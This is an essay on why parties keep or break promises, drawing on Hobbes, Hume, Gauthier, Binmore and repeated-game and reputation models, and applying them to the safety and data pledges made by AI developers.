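# Why AI developers keep or break promises: reputation in repeated games and the disposition to honour agreements

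## Why a promise needs explaining

A promise lets one party act now in reliance on what another will do later. Philosophers have asked since Plato why a self-interested party would keep a promise after collecting the benefit of it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have put the question in mathematical form. There are two main answers. On the repeated-game account, a party keeps its word because it will want others to trust it again. On the disposition account, a rational party would become disposed to keep agreements, and so would keep them even when breaking them would have no later consequences. The question now matters in practice because the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made many promises about their future conduct, and courts can't enforce many of them. The disposition account adds something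 only if the repeated-game account leaves something important unexplained.

### The Foole and the knave

Promises are hard to rely on because the two sides rarely perform at the same time. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, illustrates this in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours grow corn. One field is ripe today, the other will be ripe tomorrow, and each farmer would gain from the other's help. The farmer with the later field stays at home, because if he helped today he could rely only on gratitude tomorrow, and he expects none. His neighbour does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests. Neither man is spiteful, but each foresees that once one side has performed, the other has what it wanted and only its own share of the work left to do.

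Nearly ninety years earlier, Thomas Hobbes had written an argument for the one who moves second. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines a character called the Foole, who grants that covenants (binding agreements) exist and that people may call it unjust to break one, but denies that breaking one always goes against reason. The Foole argues that if everybody's welfare is their own affair, people should keep covenants when that serves their welfare and break them when breaking serves it better. His extreme case is a breach so profitable that the breaker can afterwards ignore other people's power and reproaches, as when an heir kills the king and takes the throne.

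Hobbes calls this reasoning specious. He considers only cases where the other party has already performed or some power can force performance, because he does not count mutual promises without security on either side as covenants. He judges whether a choice is reasonable by what the chooser could foresee, so a lucky result does not make a reckless act reasonable. In Hobbes's condition of war (life without a government), nobody can survive without confederates. Whoever breaks a covenant declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable, and no group will knowingly admit or keep him. He might get in through other people's errors, but he cannot sensibly stake his safety on them.

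Hobbes's arguments against seizing a kingdom are weaker. He says that the usurper could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and that his success would teach others to try the same. The first argument depends on the odds, and the second matters only if others can still unseat the new ruler, so neither answers a Foole who has good odds and would be secure on the throne afterwards.

The reply to the ordinary Foole also has a weakness, which is that it depends on other people finding out about the breach. In *Covenants and reputations*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2007) proved that a community can sustain honest dealing by shunning cheats, provided that its members care enough about later dealings and that something makes each cheat's identity common knowledge (everybody knows it, and knows that everybody knows it). He then removed that mechanism and simulated a community whose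 members learn about cheats only from experience and from private blacklists, which they swap when they make a deal. Half the members were cheats, and the other half kept their agreements with anyone not on their list. In an earlier version of the model, by Gaylord and D'Andria, the cheats shared truthful blacklists and did badly because word of them spread fast. Vanderschraaf let the cheats list their own victims, so that honest players would shun the victims and never hear their warnings, and reputation no longer deterred cheating effectively. The model is too simple for its numbers to be relied on, but it shows how much Hobbes's claim that others will shut out a known breaker depends on the breaker being known.

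Hume's "sensible knave" exploits this gap. In the Conclusion (Section 9) of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a man who accepts honesty as a general policy but notices particular occasions on which a breach would add a good deal to his fortune and do no considerable harm to the trust that society runs on. He follows the rule except on those occasions, and unlike the Foole he announces nothing. Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him, but offers two considerations. First, knaves intend to cheat in moderation, then give in to a larger temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. Second, an honest man values his own good opinion of himself above anything he could gain by cheating. In *Hume's Ethics* (2023), Peter Millican calls it debatable whether this is a fully satisfactory answer.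 It probably is not, because a careful knave can use the warning about temptation to cheat more carefully, and the appeal to self-respect works only on people who have it.

Gauthier (1982), in *Three against Justice*, set the Foole and the knave beside Plato's Lydian shepherd, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill his king. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, combined the three into a cheat whose breaches nobody can trace and who cares only about what others will give or withhold. Vanderschraaf replies that the cheat's power of concealment may not last, and that if breaches pile up, people may stop keeping faith with anyone, which hurts the cheat too. Both replies point to a future loss the cheat had overlooked, so neither works against a cheat who has already taken such losses into account.

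### The game

Suppose two parties, A and B, exchange promises, and each then either keeps its promise or breaks it. If both keep their promises, each gets 3. If both break them, each gets 1. If only one breaks its promise, that party gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The units are arbitrary. In a single meeting, only the order of the four payoffs matters, and game theorists call any game with this order a prisoner's dilemma.

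Suppose A and B meet once and nothing later depends on what they do. This is a one-shot game. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by breaking. Breaking gives A more whatever B does, so game theorists say that breaking *dominates* keeping. The same is true for B, so both break their promises and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept them.

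In a one-shot game, A does better by breaking whatever B does, and the more A trusts B to keep, the more A gains by breaking. If B keeps with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from keeping and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from breaking. The advantage of breaking is therefore 1 + *p*, which rises from 1 when A is certain that B will break to 2 when A is certain that B will keep.

Taking turns does not help either. Suppose that B moves first and A chooses after seeing what B did. If B keeps the promise, A gets 5 for breaking and 3 for keeping, so A breaks. B foresees this and expects 0 for keeping and 1 for breaking, so B breaks too. This is backward induction, reasoning from the last step back to the first, and Vanderschraaf credits Hume's story of the two farmers with the basics of it. Exchanging promises does not help, because words alone do not change any of the four payoffs. On Hume's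 account, a promise binds because whoever makes one accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails, and that penalty lies outside the single game.

The table is simplified in that it gives neither party a way to refuse a deal. Hobbes and Hume expect people to shun a cheat rather than cheat him back, so Vanderschraaf adds a third option, a boycott, to his version. In the table, the payoff of 1 can stand for either mutual cheating or going separate ways. Hobbes and Hume also condemn only the breach that earns the 5. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote on Hobbes, called this an offensive violation, as distinct from the defensive violation of a party that expects the other side to break the agreement and wants to avoid the 0.

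Hume's appeal to self-respect does not solve the puzzle, because the payoffs must already include everything the parties care about. If an honest man lost more than 2 units of peace of mind by cheating a keeper, he would end up with less than the 3 he gets by keeping his word. He would gladly keep it, and he would not be playing this game. The puzzle concerns parties whose payoff for cheating a keeper is still 5 after any such loss is counted.

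### Two ways out

The argument for breaking a promise requires that nothing later depends on the choice and that B is equally likely to keep its promise regardless of what kind of party A is, so the same *p* goes into both sums. Each of the two accounts drops one of these assumptions.

The repeated-game account treats the choice as one in a series. Hume's farmers would see many harvests together, and in the *Treatise* he says that he can learn to do a service for a man he does not care about, because he foresees a service in return and more of the same afterwards. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can react to what happened before, so a breach brings a gain today and a loss in later rounds. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how much the later rounds count. Game theorists have shown, in a family of results called the folk theorem, that sufficiently patient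 players can sustain cooperation in this way. On this account, the parties do not need good character, because each keeps its word out of self-interest.

The disposition account keeps the one-shot game unchanged but assumes a different kind of player. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, answers the Foole by comparing two kinds of person. A straightforward maximiser always takes the act with the highest payoff at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with those she expects to keep them, even when a breach would have a higher payoff. She can expect to do better than he does so long as others can tell the two apart, since they will make agreements with her that they would refuse to make with him. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, splits the argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition because having it makes a person better off,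 and the second is that once she has it, it is rational to act on it. The move from the first step to the second is the hard part, since the breach still has a payoff of 5 at the moment of acting. Proponents of functional decision theory also say that an agent should keep some agreements when no future dealings depend on them, but for a different reason. On this more recent theory, an agent should choose as if settling what its decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

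### Three senses of "redundant"

The claim that the repeated-game account makes the disposition account redundant could mean three different things, and a reader could accept one of them and reject the others.

An observer may want to know why a company kept a promise it could have gained by breaking. If the company stood to lose more in later dealings than it could gain by the breach, the observer need not suppose that it had a disposition to honour agreements. But the two explanations predict the same conduct most of the time. A constrained maximiser, which has such a disposition, and a straightforward maximiser, which does not, will both keep their word while they expect a long relationship, and will behave differently only near its end. A long record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the informative cases are those in which the promiser had little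 left to lose. It is also unclear what a disposition would consist in for an organisation, given that its staff, board and owners change.

The claim that the disposition account is redundant may instead be about reasons. A director who finds that the company can break a promise without consequences may ask whether there is any reason to keep it. The repeated-game account can't supply one, since it finds reasons only in consequences. The disposition account is redundant here too only if no such reason exists, in which case the Foole was right about such cases. A dispute between the game theorist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Gerald Gaus comes close to this point. Binmore, whom Vanderschraaf counts among the modern heirs of Hobbes and Hume, prescribes "straight thought" as a cure for the "crooked thinking" of philosophers. Gaus and Thrasher (2022), in *Philosophic Fables*, reply that his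 account does not quite relieve what troubled thinkers like Gauthier. They seem right at least that explaining why people mostly keep agreements doesn't help someone who has found an exception and wants to know what to do.

Or the claim may be about the design of institutions. In a 1963 lecture, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), Friedrich Hayek praised Hume for knowing that in politics one must suppose every man a knave. This is advice to people who write rules, and Hume himself thought it false as a description of mankind. A regulator who follows it will write rules that even a knave would obey, and will treat any further honesty as a bonus. Vanderschraaf shows that such an arrangement needs, at a minimum, something that makes breaches common knowledge. He mentions a model of medieval trade fairs in which a judge, for a fee, hears complaints of cheating, and a guilty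 merchant must either pay restitution or lose access to the fair. The merchants' character hardly matters where a designer can set up something like that judge, but it matters a great deal where breaches stay hidden or the guilty party no longer needs the fair.

AI developers make promises to almost everyone they deal with. They tell governments that they will test models before release, staff that they may raise concerns or that safety research will have resources, and customers how the company will use their data. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies that say what a developer will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities, and they offer to slow down if their rivals do the same. Often the other side performs first. An engineer takes the job, or a legislature holds off from legislating, before the developer has to keep its promise. Outsiders can seldom check whether a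 company has done what it said inside its own laboratories, which gives it the chance to cheat undetected that the sensible knave looks for. A developer that expects its rivals to break their word can also call its own breach defensive. Several developers say that they aim to build systems more capable than people at most work. This could give one of them a decisive advantage, a lead so large that, like the heir who gains a kingdom in the Foole's example, it no longer needs the cooperation of those it made promises to.

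## Repeated dealings as a sufficient reason to keep promises

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma with each other a hundred times, for pennies. Defecting was the dominant choice for both players in every round, yet both defected in only 14 rounds and both cooperated in 60. Flood concluded that game theory had failed as a description of behaviour. The mathematician John Nash read Flood's report and disagreed. He said the two had played one long game rather than a hundred separate ones. Each could react to what the other had done, which can give a self-interested player good reason to cooperate.

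Nash described a rule that game theorists now call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player fails to, then never cooperate again. If both players follow it and the game has no known end, they are in what came to be called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The hundred-round game did have a known end, and Nash admitted that never cooperating was still its only exact equilibrium, but he thought a hundred rounds too many for real players to reason back from the last one. If his argument holds for promises generally, a company that expects to deal with the same people for long enough has sufficient reason to keep its promises to them, even if it has no disposition to honour agreements.

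### How much the future has to count

Suppose A and B play the promise game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, round after round with no known last round, and both follow grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. If a company values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance it will still be dealing with the same partner, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

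If A always keeps its word, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ). If A breaks its word now, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good as breaking when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

By breaching, A gains 2 units once and loses 2 units in every later round. When the discount factor δ is 0.5, those later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. At 0.72 they are worth more than 2, so the company with that discount factor does better by keeping its word, whatever its character. The threat of breach in every later round is believable because once both sides are breaking their promises, neither gains by being the only one to keep them.

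Milder retaliation requires more patience. If both sides break for two rounds after a breach and then start afresh, δ has to be at least about 0.62. If they break for only one round, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, since A gains 2 today and loses only 2 tomorrow. Some trades do exclude offenders permanently. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) describes the Antwerp diamond market, where traders pass stones back and forth for inspection without written contracts because any suspicion of misconduct shuts a trader out from then on. Among people who live or work together, he observes, penalties are usually small, since the next offender may be oneself or a friend. B may also forgive because B loses 2 units in each round of retaliation too, and if B has nobody else to deal with, A may reasonably expect B to come back.

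The threshold also rises with the payoff from a breach. If that payoff were 21 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least (21 − 3)/(21 − 1), or 0.9, and if it were 101, at least 0.98. For any fixed discount factor below 1, some breach is profitable enough to be worth the permanent loss of the relationship.

### What the folk theorem allows

Grim trigger is one example of a much more general result. In the early 1950s, several game theorists worked out that repetition can sustain many patterns of play. The result became known as the folk theorem because nobody published a full statement of it for some time. James Friedman published a version in 1971, showing that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. They do so by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. In the promise game, the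 one-shot equilibrium is for both sides to break their promises, which gives each a payoff of 1, so they can sustain any pattern that gives both more than 1 on average.

Friedman also showed that the rounds do not all have to be the same game. This matters for companies, which make one kind of promise to their staff this year and another kind to a regulator the next. His proof requires the temptations and penalties to stay within bounds, so that a high enough discount factor can make the penalty outweigh every temptation.

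In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger version. It uses a player's minimax payoff, which is the most the player can secure when everyone else is doing their worst to them. Holding a player to that payoff may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies reward players for carrying out the punishment. With three or more players, the result also requires a technical condition that lets the group punish one offender without punishing everyone. In the promise game, A's minimax payoff is the same as A's payoff in the one-shot equilibrium, because the worst B can do is break, and A's best reply then earns 1.

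The theorems apply to a promise only if the players are patient and there is no round they know to be the last. *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow* identifies three viable ways around a known last round, one of which makes the players unsure what type of person they are facing. The early theorems also assume that everyone sees what everyone else has done. Later work relaxed this assumption, showing for example that cooperation can survive when all the players see the same noisy signal of one another's conduct, as long as the noise is limited.

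Even when all these conditions hold, the folk theorem does not predict that people will keep their promises. Suppose A breaks every third promise and B keeps all of its own, so that A averages about 3.7 a round and B averages 2. If each would respond to any departure from this pattern by breaking every promise from then on, and the discount factor is at least 0.75, neither gains by departing. B tolerates being cheated because it would get only 1 a round if both broke their promises. It is also an equilibrium for both to break every promise, whatever the discount factor. Vanderschraaf proves a similar result for a whole community, in which some members sometimes cheat others, who tolerate it because starting a boycott would leave them worse off. He concludes that rationality alone does not explain reciprocal cooperation.

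Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, accepts this and treats it as the main problem to solve. He argues that there are a great many cooperative equilibria and that people's sense of fairness evolved as a way to choose among them. So a self-interested company's conduct depends partly on what its partners have come to treat as a breach. If they don't object when it publishes a safety report three months late, publishing late may be part of the equilibrium.

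### Binmore's case against Gauthier

Binmore calls all of people's dealings with one another the game of life. On his account, a society's moral rules are shared understandings that bring its members to one of the game's many equilibria. People's goals sometimes conflict, and without an outside enforcer only an equilibrium can last, since under any other arrangement somebody would gain by departing from it. Binmore doesn't count the courts and the police as outside enforcers, because judges and police officers are players in the game too. He argues that a society would stop working in the long run if their duties ran against their own incentives.

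Hume asked what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that the duties it recommends are in each person's true interest. Gauthier opened *Morals by agreement* by denying that duty is only a matter of interest, since morals would then be superfluous. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, sides with Hume. He grants that people would often gain by binding their own future conduct, and that better societies would be possible if they could, but he calls the idea that they can do so without enforcement "indefensible". Announcing a commitment does not create one, and a listener should ask whether the promised act will still be the speaker's best choice when the time comes. Appealing to natural laws that hold people to their agreements does not help, because one must then explain what enforces those laws.

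Binmore also argues from what the payoffs mean. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, so giving A a payoff of 5 for breaking and 3 for keeping means only that A would break if it knew that B was going to keep. Saying that a rational A would keep in a one-shot game therefore contradicts the description of A. Binmore compares this point to 2 + 2 = 4. He is right that nobody whose choices the table describes will keep a promise in a single round, but this settles less than he suggests, because Gauthier asks whether a person would do better by becoming someone whose choices the table does not describe.

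Binmore's better argument against that possibility is that there is little evidence that people have an internal mechanism committing them to keep agreements. He also asks why evolution would have preserved one. Others would have to be able to detect the mechanism, because a constrained maximiser gains only when others can recognise her as one, and Gauthier has a formula for how reliable the recognition must be. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls reliance on such recognition the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. Such deceit shows that people often fail to recognise a cheat, but not that they do no better than chance, which is a more relevant question for Gauthier.

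Laboratory results support Binmore up to a point. He reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, and explains this as a habit from ordinary life, where most dealings are repeated. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a game among the Orma, an East African people, in which players could contribute to a common fund. Her research assistants recognised it as *harambee*, the village custom of collecting for projects such as a school. The Orma gave generously, although the game, unlike the custom, had no penalty for giving nothing. When people play such games repeatedly with a new partner each time, they lose the habit. John Ledyard and David Sally each surveyed a large number of experiments and found that 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

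However, this explanation partly supports the disposition account. If people carry a habit of cooperation into a game where it leaves them worse off, they have a disposition in the ordinary sense, a settled tendency to act against their interests at the time. Binmore claims that experience removes this tendency, and the surveys support him where people can practise. A party that meets a situation only once gets no practice, so the habit might well decide what it does. This is doubtful for a company, because a board that takes legal and financial advice can work out the payoffs before it acts instead of learning them by trial and error.

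In his doctoral thesis *Morals by Convention* (University of York, 2012), Vangelis Chiotis looks for a position between the two. He objects that Gauthier never explains how people come to internalise the disposition. In his version, repeated dealings give rise to social conventions, which support cooperation and help people learn one another's dispositions. On this view repetition produces and maintains dispositions rather than making them redundant, so they should weaken as the repeated dealings end.

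Herbert Gintis, an economist who shares Binmore's evolutionary approach to morality, argues in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) that the equilibria of the folk theorem are not dynamically stable in games with several players, so a group knocked away from one need not return to it. In *Cooperation* (2007), Bowles and Gintis survey models of self-interested players and find that, with imperfect information, cooperation falls rapidly as groups get larger and errors more frequent. This decline matters little for a promise between two firms that watch each other closely, but much more for a promise to a large and scattered public, few of whom can tell whether the company has kept it.

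### Who has to know

Binmore's account has the same proviso. He says that self-interest can be enough if people can monitor one another without too much effort, as they presumably could in small hunter-gatherer bands. Vanderschraaf's model shows how much this monitoring matters. At each stage, members of a community meet in pairs, and each can perform, double-cross or boycott. If both perform, each gets 1. If one double-crosses a partner who performs, the cheat gets 1 + *g* and the victim loses *l*. If both double-cross, each loses *c*, which may be zero, and if either boycotts, both get 0. Subtracting 1 from each of the promise game's payoffs and halving the result makes it fit this scheme with *g* = 1.

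Vanderschraaf calls one strategy in this game Humean. Its followers perform with anyone who is innocent and boycott anyone who is guilty. A member becomes guilty by failing to perform with an innocent partner, or by making a deal with a guilty one, however the deal turns out. Vanderschraaf assumes that everybody learns of every offence and that each member has the same chance *x* of meeting a partner at every stage. He proves that the community can then sustain the Humean strategy if each member's discount factor is at least (1 + *g* − *x*)/(1 + *g*). With *g* = 1 and a meeting at every stage, this threshold is 0.5, the same as before. If members meet a partner at only half the stages, the threshold rises to 0.75, because they lose less from a boycott.

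He then supposes that an offence becomes public only with probability *q*. The sufficient discount factor is now (1 + *g* − *x*)/(1 + *g* − *x* + *qx*). The table gives the results for *g* = 1 and a meeting at every stage.

| Chance that everyone learns of a breach | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.50 |
| One in two | 0.67 |
| One in ten | 0.91 |
| None | No value below 1 is enough |

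When news of the cheating does not spread, even the victim keeps dealing with the cheat. If he refused, others in the community would see him boycotting someone they believe is innocent, and might judge the victim guilty instead. An employee who is the only one who knows that a company has broken a promise may face a similar problem.

Delayed detection has much the same effect as secrecy. If A can break its promises for five rounds before B finds out and retaliates permanently, A gets 5 in each of those rounds. A then has reason to keep its promises only if δ⁵ ≥ 0.5, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.87.

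If every member has a small chance of breaking a promise by mistake at each stage, everybody will eventually be boycotting everybody else. A community can avoid this by forgiving offenders after a time, but its members then need to know when each offence took place, as well as who committed it, so that they know when to end the boycott. False accusations do similar damage, whether the body that announces guilt is careless or corrupt.

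In Vanderschraaf's simulations of a community with only gossip, the success of cheats who lied about their victims depended partly on their share of the population. When three-quarters of the members were honest, these cheats led at first, but the honest members gradually overtook them. When three-quarters were cheats, the honest members lost steadily. Even cheats who always double-crossed but never lied did better than honest members when they made up 95 per cent of the population. So a good reputation is worth most among people who mostly keep their word, and a company that believes its rivals are all cheating has less reason to protect its own reputation.

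### Which breaches the market punishes

Companies listed on a stock exchange come closer than most to meeting the information condition. Regulators announce many of their enforcement actions, the press reports them, and share prices respond quickly. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a bad reputation costs a company. They measure how much market value it loses as news of its misconduct comes out, then subtract the part that fines, damages and corrected accounts can explain. They attribute the rest to reputation, reasoning that investors expect customers, lenders and suppliers to offer the company worse terms from then on.

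Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated the losses of 585 companies against which American regulators took action for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated its market value, a company lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth came out. Legal penalties explained $0.36 of the additional loss and lost reputation explained $2.71, about seven and a half times as much. For these companies, the response that Hobbes and Hume expected from other people was a far heavier penalty than the courts and regulators imposed.

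Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 breaches of environmental rules by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. These companies lost market value too, and larger legal penalties went with larger losses. But the losses were about the same size as the penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Investors seem to have estimated the cost of fines and clean-up and assumed that business would otherwise go on as before.

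This is probably because the two kinds of misconduct hurt different people. False accounts hurt investors and lenders, who decide the terms on which the company will next raise money. False accounts also give customers and suppliers reason to doubt whatever else the company tells them. Pollution mostly hurts people who live nearby, and few of them buy from the company or lend to it, so they have no later round in which to retaliate. In terms of the promise game, a polluter collects its 5 from one group and goes on collecting 3 a round from another.

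The comparison is an imperfect test of promise-keeping. A company that pollutes has usually broken a law and not a promise, so its customers may learn nothing about how it will treat them. If it broke a public pledge not to pollute, they might reasonably wonder about its other pledges. The subtraction also counts as reputation any loss of value that the researchers could not trace to something else. Both studies cover only companies that regulators caught, and at least 585 companies misreported despite the risk of this loss. If regulators catch one misreporter in ten, a company tempted to misreport should count only a tenth of the loss, and the executives who decide may have sold their shares or left before it comes.

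A business customer that learns an AI developer has misused its data can switch to a rival, so the developer has a commercial reason to keep its promises about that data. A promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release mainly protects the public, and many members of the public have no dealings with the developer that they could break off. Repeated dealings give the developer a reason to keep such a promise only if someone it will need again is prepared to act on the public's behalf. A legislature could pass a law, a government department could buy elsewhere, and skilled staff could leave. Each would first have to find out about the breach and be able to manage without the developer.

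## Reputation as a belief about character

Under grim trigger, each party knows that the other is self-interested. B watches A's conduct to decide whether to retaliate, and learns nothing about A's character when A keeps a promise. By a reputation, though, people usually mean a belief about what somebody is like, and a second family of models treats it that way. Observers in these models are unsure what sort of party they face. They give some small probability to its being a commitment type, a player who always acts in one fixed way, such as keeping its word. An opportunist, who keeps promises only when it benefits from doing so, can then gain by imitating the commitment type. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson introduced such types in 1982 to resolve the chain-store paradox, a puzzle about games with a known last round, but the idea also applies to relationships with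 no fixed end.

### How a record changes a belief

Suppose a company promises careful work to a long series of customers, each of whom deals with it once and can see its record. The earlier promise game does not fit this case because a partner who deals with the company only once does better by breaking its own promise, whatever it believes about the company. The payoffs below, with the company's first, come from an example in *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020).

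| | Customer relies on the promise | Customer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps** | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Company breaks** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The company always gets 1 more from breaking a promise than from keeping it. In a single meeting, an opportunist therefore breaks its promise, the customer expects this and stays away, and both get 0. If the company could publicly bind itself to keep its promises, customers would rely on them and it would get 1 each time, which is its commitment payoff. A customer relies on the promise if the company is at least 50% likely to keep it.

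Now suppose customers start with a belief, *μ*, of 1 per cent that the company is honest, meaning that it always keeps its promises. Let *r* be the chance that an opportunist would keep the promise this time. The customer then estimates the chance that the company will keep its promise as *P* = *μ* + (1 − *μ*)*r*. If *r* is 30 per cent, *P* is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 31 per cent, so the customer stays away. If the company does careful work anyway, Bayes's rule (the rule for revising a probability on new evidence) raises the next customer's belief to *μ*/*P*, which is 0.01/0.307, or 3.3 per cent. If the company breaks its promise, the belief drops to zero permanently, since an honest company never breaks a promise.

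If customers had been sure that even an opportunist would keep this promise, *P* would have been 1 and the belief would have stayed at 1 per cent. A kept promise is evidence of honesty only to the extent that observers thought an opportunist might break it.

### How long customers can go on doubting

This limits how many customers can stay away. A customer stays away only when *P* is below one half, and dividing *μ* by *P* then more than doubles it. If the company keeps every promise, the belief that it is honest passes 64 per cent after six customers have stayed away. A seventh doubling would take it above 100 per cent, which is impossible. The exact limit is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or about 6.6, so at most six customers can ever stay away.

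Levine and Fudenberg proved the general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) gives a short proof along the lines above. If customers start with belief *μ*₀ and need to be at least *q* sure, there are at most ln *μ*₀ / ln *q* doubtful rounds.

| Starting belief that the company is honest | Customers need 50% confidence | Customers need 90% confidence |
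|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 rounds | 43 rounds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 rounds | 65 rounds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 rounds | 131 rounds |

The starting belief matters surprisingly little. Making honest companies ten thousand times rarer only triples the wait.

The company must still be patient enough to accept the early losses. In the worst case it loses 1 in each of the first six rounds and gains 1 in every round after that, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶ − 1 per round. This guaranteed average is 0.88 with a discount factor of 0.99, close to the commitment payoff, but only 0.06 with a factor of 0.9. If the discount factor is below about 0.89, the guarantee is less than the 0 the company could get by breaking every promise, so it doesn't help a company with the discount factor of 0.72 used earlier.

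A patient company gets close to its commitment payoff or better in every equilibrium, whereas the folk theorem allows almost any outcome. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist can support a wide range of outcomes by choosing which odd type observers suspect, which made the approach look arbitrary. Levine and Fudenberg's lower bound on the company's payoff holds even if observers suspect many types, provided that the honest one is among them.

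The bound also requires observers to see what the company does when nobody relies on it. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying when the two sides do not move at the same time, because different strategies may then look the same to observers. If customers who stay away never learn whether the company would have done careful work, it cannot earn their trust by being careful. Similarly, if an AI developer promises to stop training when a model crosses some danger threshold, an honest developer and an opportunist behave identically until a model crosses it, so observers have no reason to change their beliefs about the developer.

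A company can earn a high payoff and still break many of its promises. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how often a patient player must act honestly when it can build a reputation. With the payoffs above, their formula gives a minimum of one third of rounds. In the equilibrium that reaches this minimum, customers rely on the company in two thirds of rounds, and it keeps its promise in half of those. In the remaining third, nobody relies on it and it keeps none of its promises. The company averages 1 a round, as much as an honest company with trusting customers, while customers average 0, no better than if they had stayed away. The possibility of an honest type therefore protects the company's income much more than it protects customers.

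### A reputation for keeping one's word

The honest company so far does the same thing in every round, but most companies promise different things at different times. In the example by Fudenberg and colleagues, the cost of careful work varies, and in an expensive round the company gets −1 from it even when the customer relies on the promise. Suppose four rounds in five are cheap. A company that always does careful work for trusting customers averages 0.6. If it instead announces each time what it will do, and customers believe it, it averages 0.8, so a reputation for honesty is more valuable here than a reputation for careful work, because the company can skip careful work in expensive rounds without deceiving anyone.

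It is also harder to secure. The three economists describe an equilibrium in which the company, honest or not, always announces and delivers careless work, and customers always stay away. Customers take any announcement of careful work as a sign that the company is an opportunist. An honest company that announced careful work and delivered it would lose 1 in that round and gain no credit, because later customers would see only that it had kept its word, which they expected anyway. If the public came to regard every ambitious safety pledge as publicity, an honest AI developer would be in a similar position, with little reason to pledge more than it would have done anyway.

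Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, the published version of the paper, prove that a patient company can escape this trap under two conditions. First, each possible action must sometimes be the only one available to the company, as when an inspection forces it to do careful work. An honest company must then sometimes announce careful work, so customers cannot treat the announcement as proof of dishonesty. Second, the company must usually know, when it makes an announcement, what it will be able to do. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but by the end of the year losses in newly acquired foreign businesses had wiped out the surplus. An observer who sees only an unpaid bonus cannot tell whether the company was unable to pay or chose not to. When such accidents are frequent, a company's reputation can decline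 on average even if it keeps every promise it can. AI developers make promises about systems whose abilities they cannot predict well, so they may often fail to meet the second condition.

One of their results goes against the usual case for transparency. If observers can see everything the company promised and did, rather than only whether it kept its promises, there are equilibria in which an opportunist gets less than its commitment payoff (1.75 in their example, against at least 1.8). Observers then compare its promises with those an honest company would have made, and an honest company may want different things from the opportunist. A full record can therefore weaken an opportunist's incentive to imitate honesty, though the loss in the example is small.

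### How reputations wear away

In the models so far, observers know whether the company has kept its word. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study observers who see only a noisy signal, which could follow either honest or dishonest conduct. They prove that if breaking its word would benefit an opportunist most in a single round, observers will almost surely learn its type eventually, so it cannot keep a reputation for honesty for ever.

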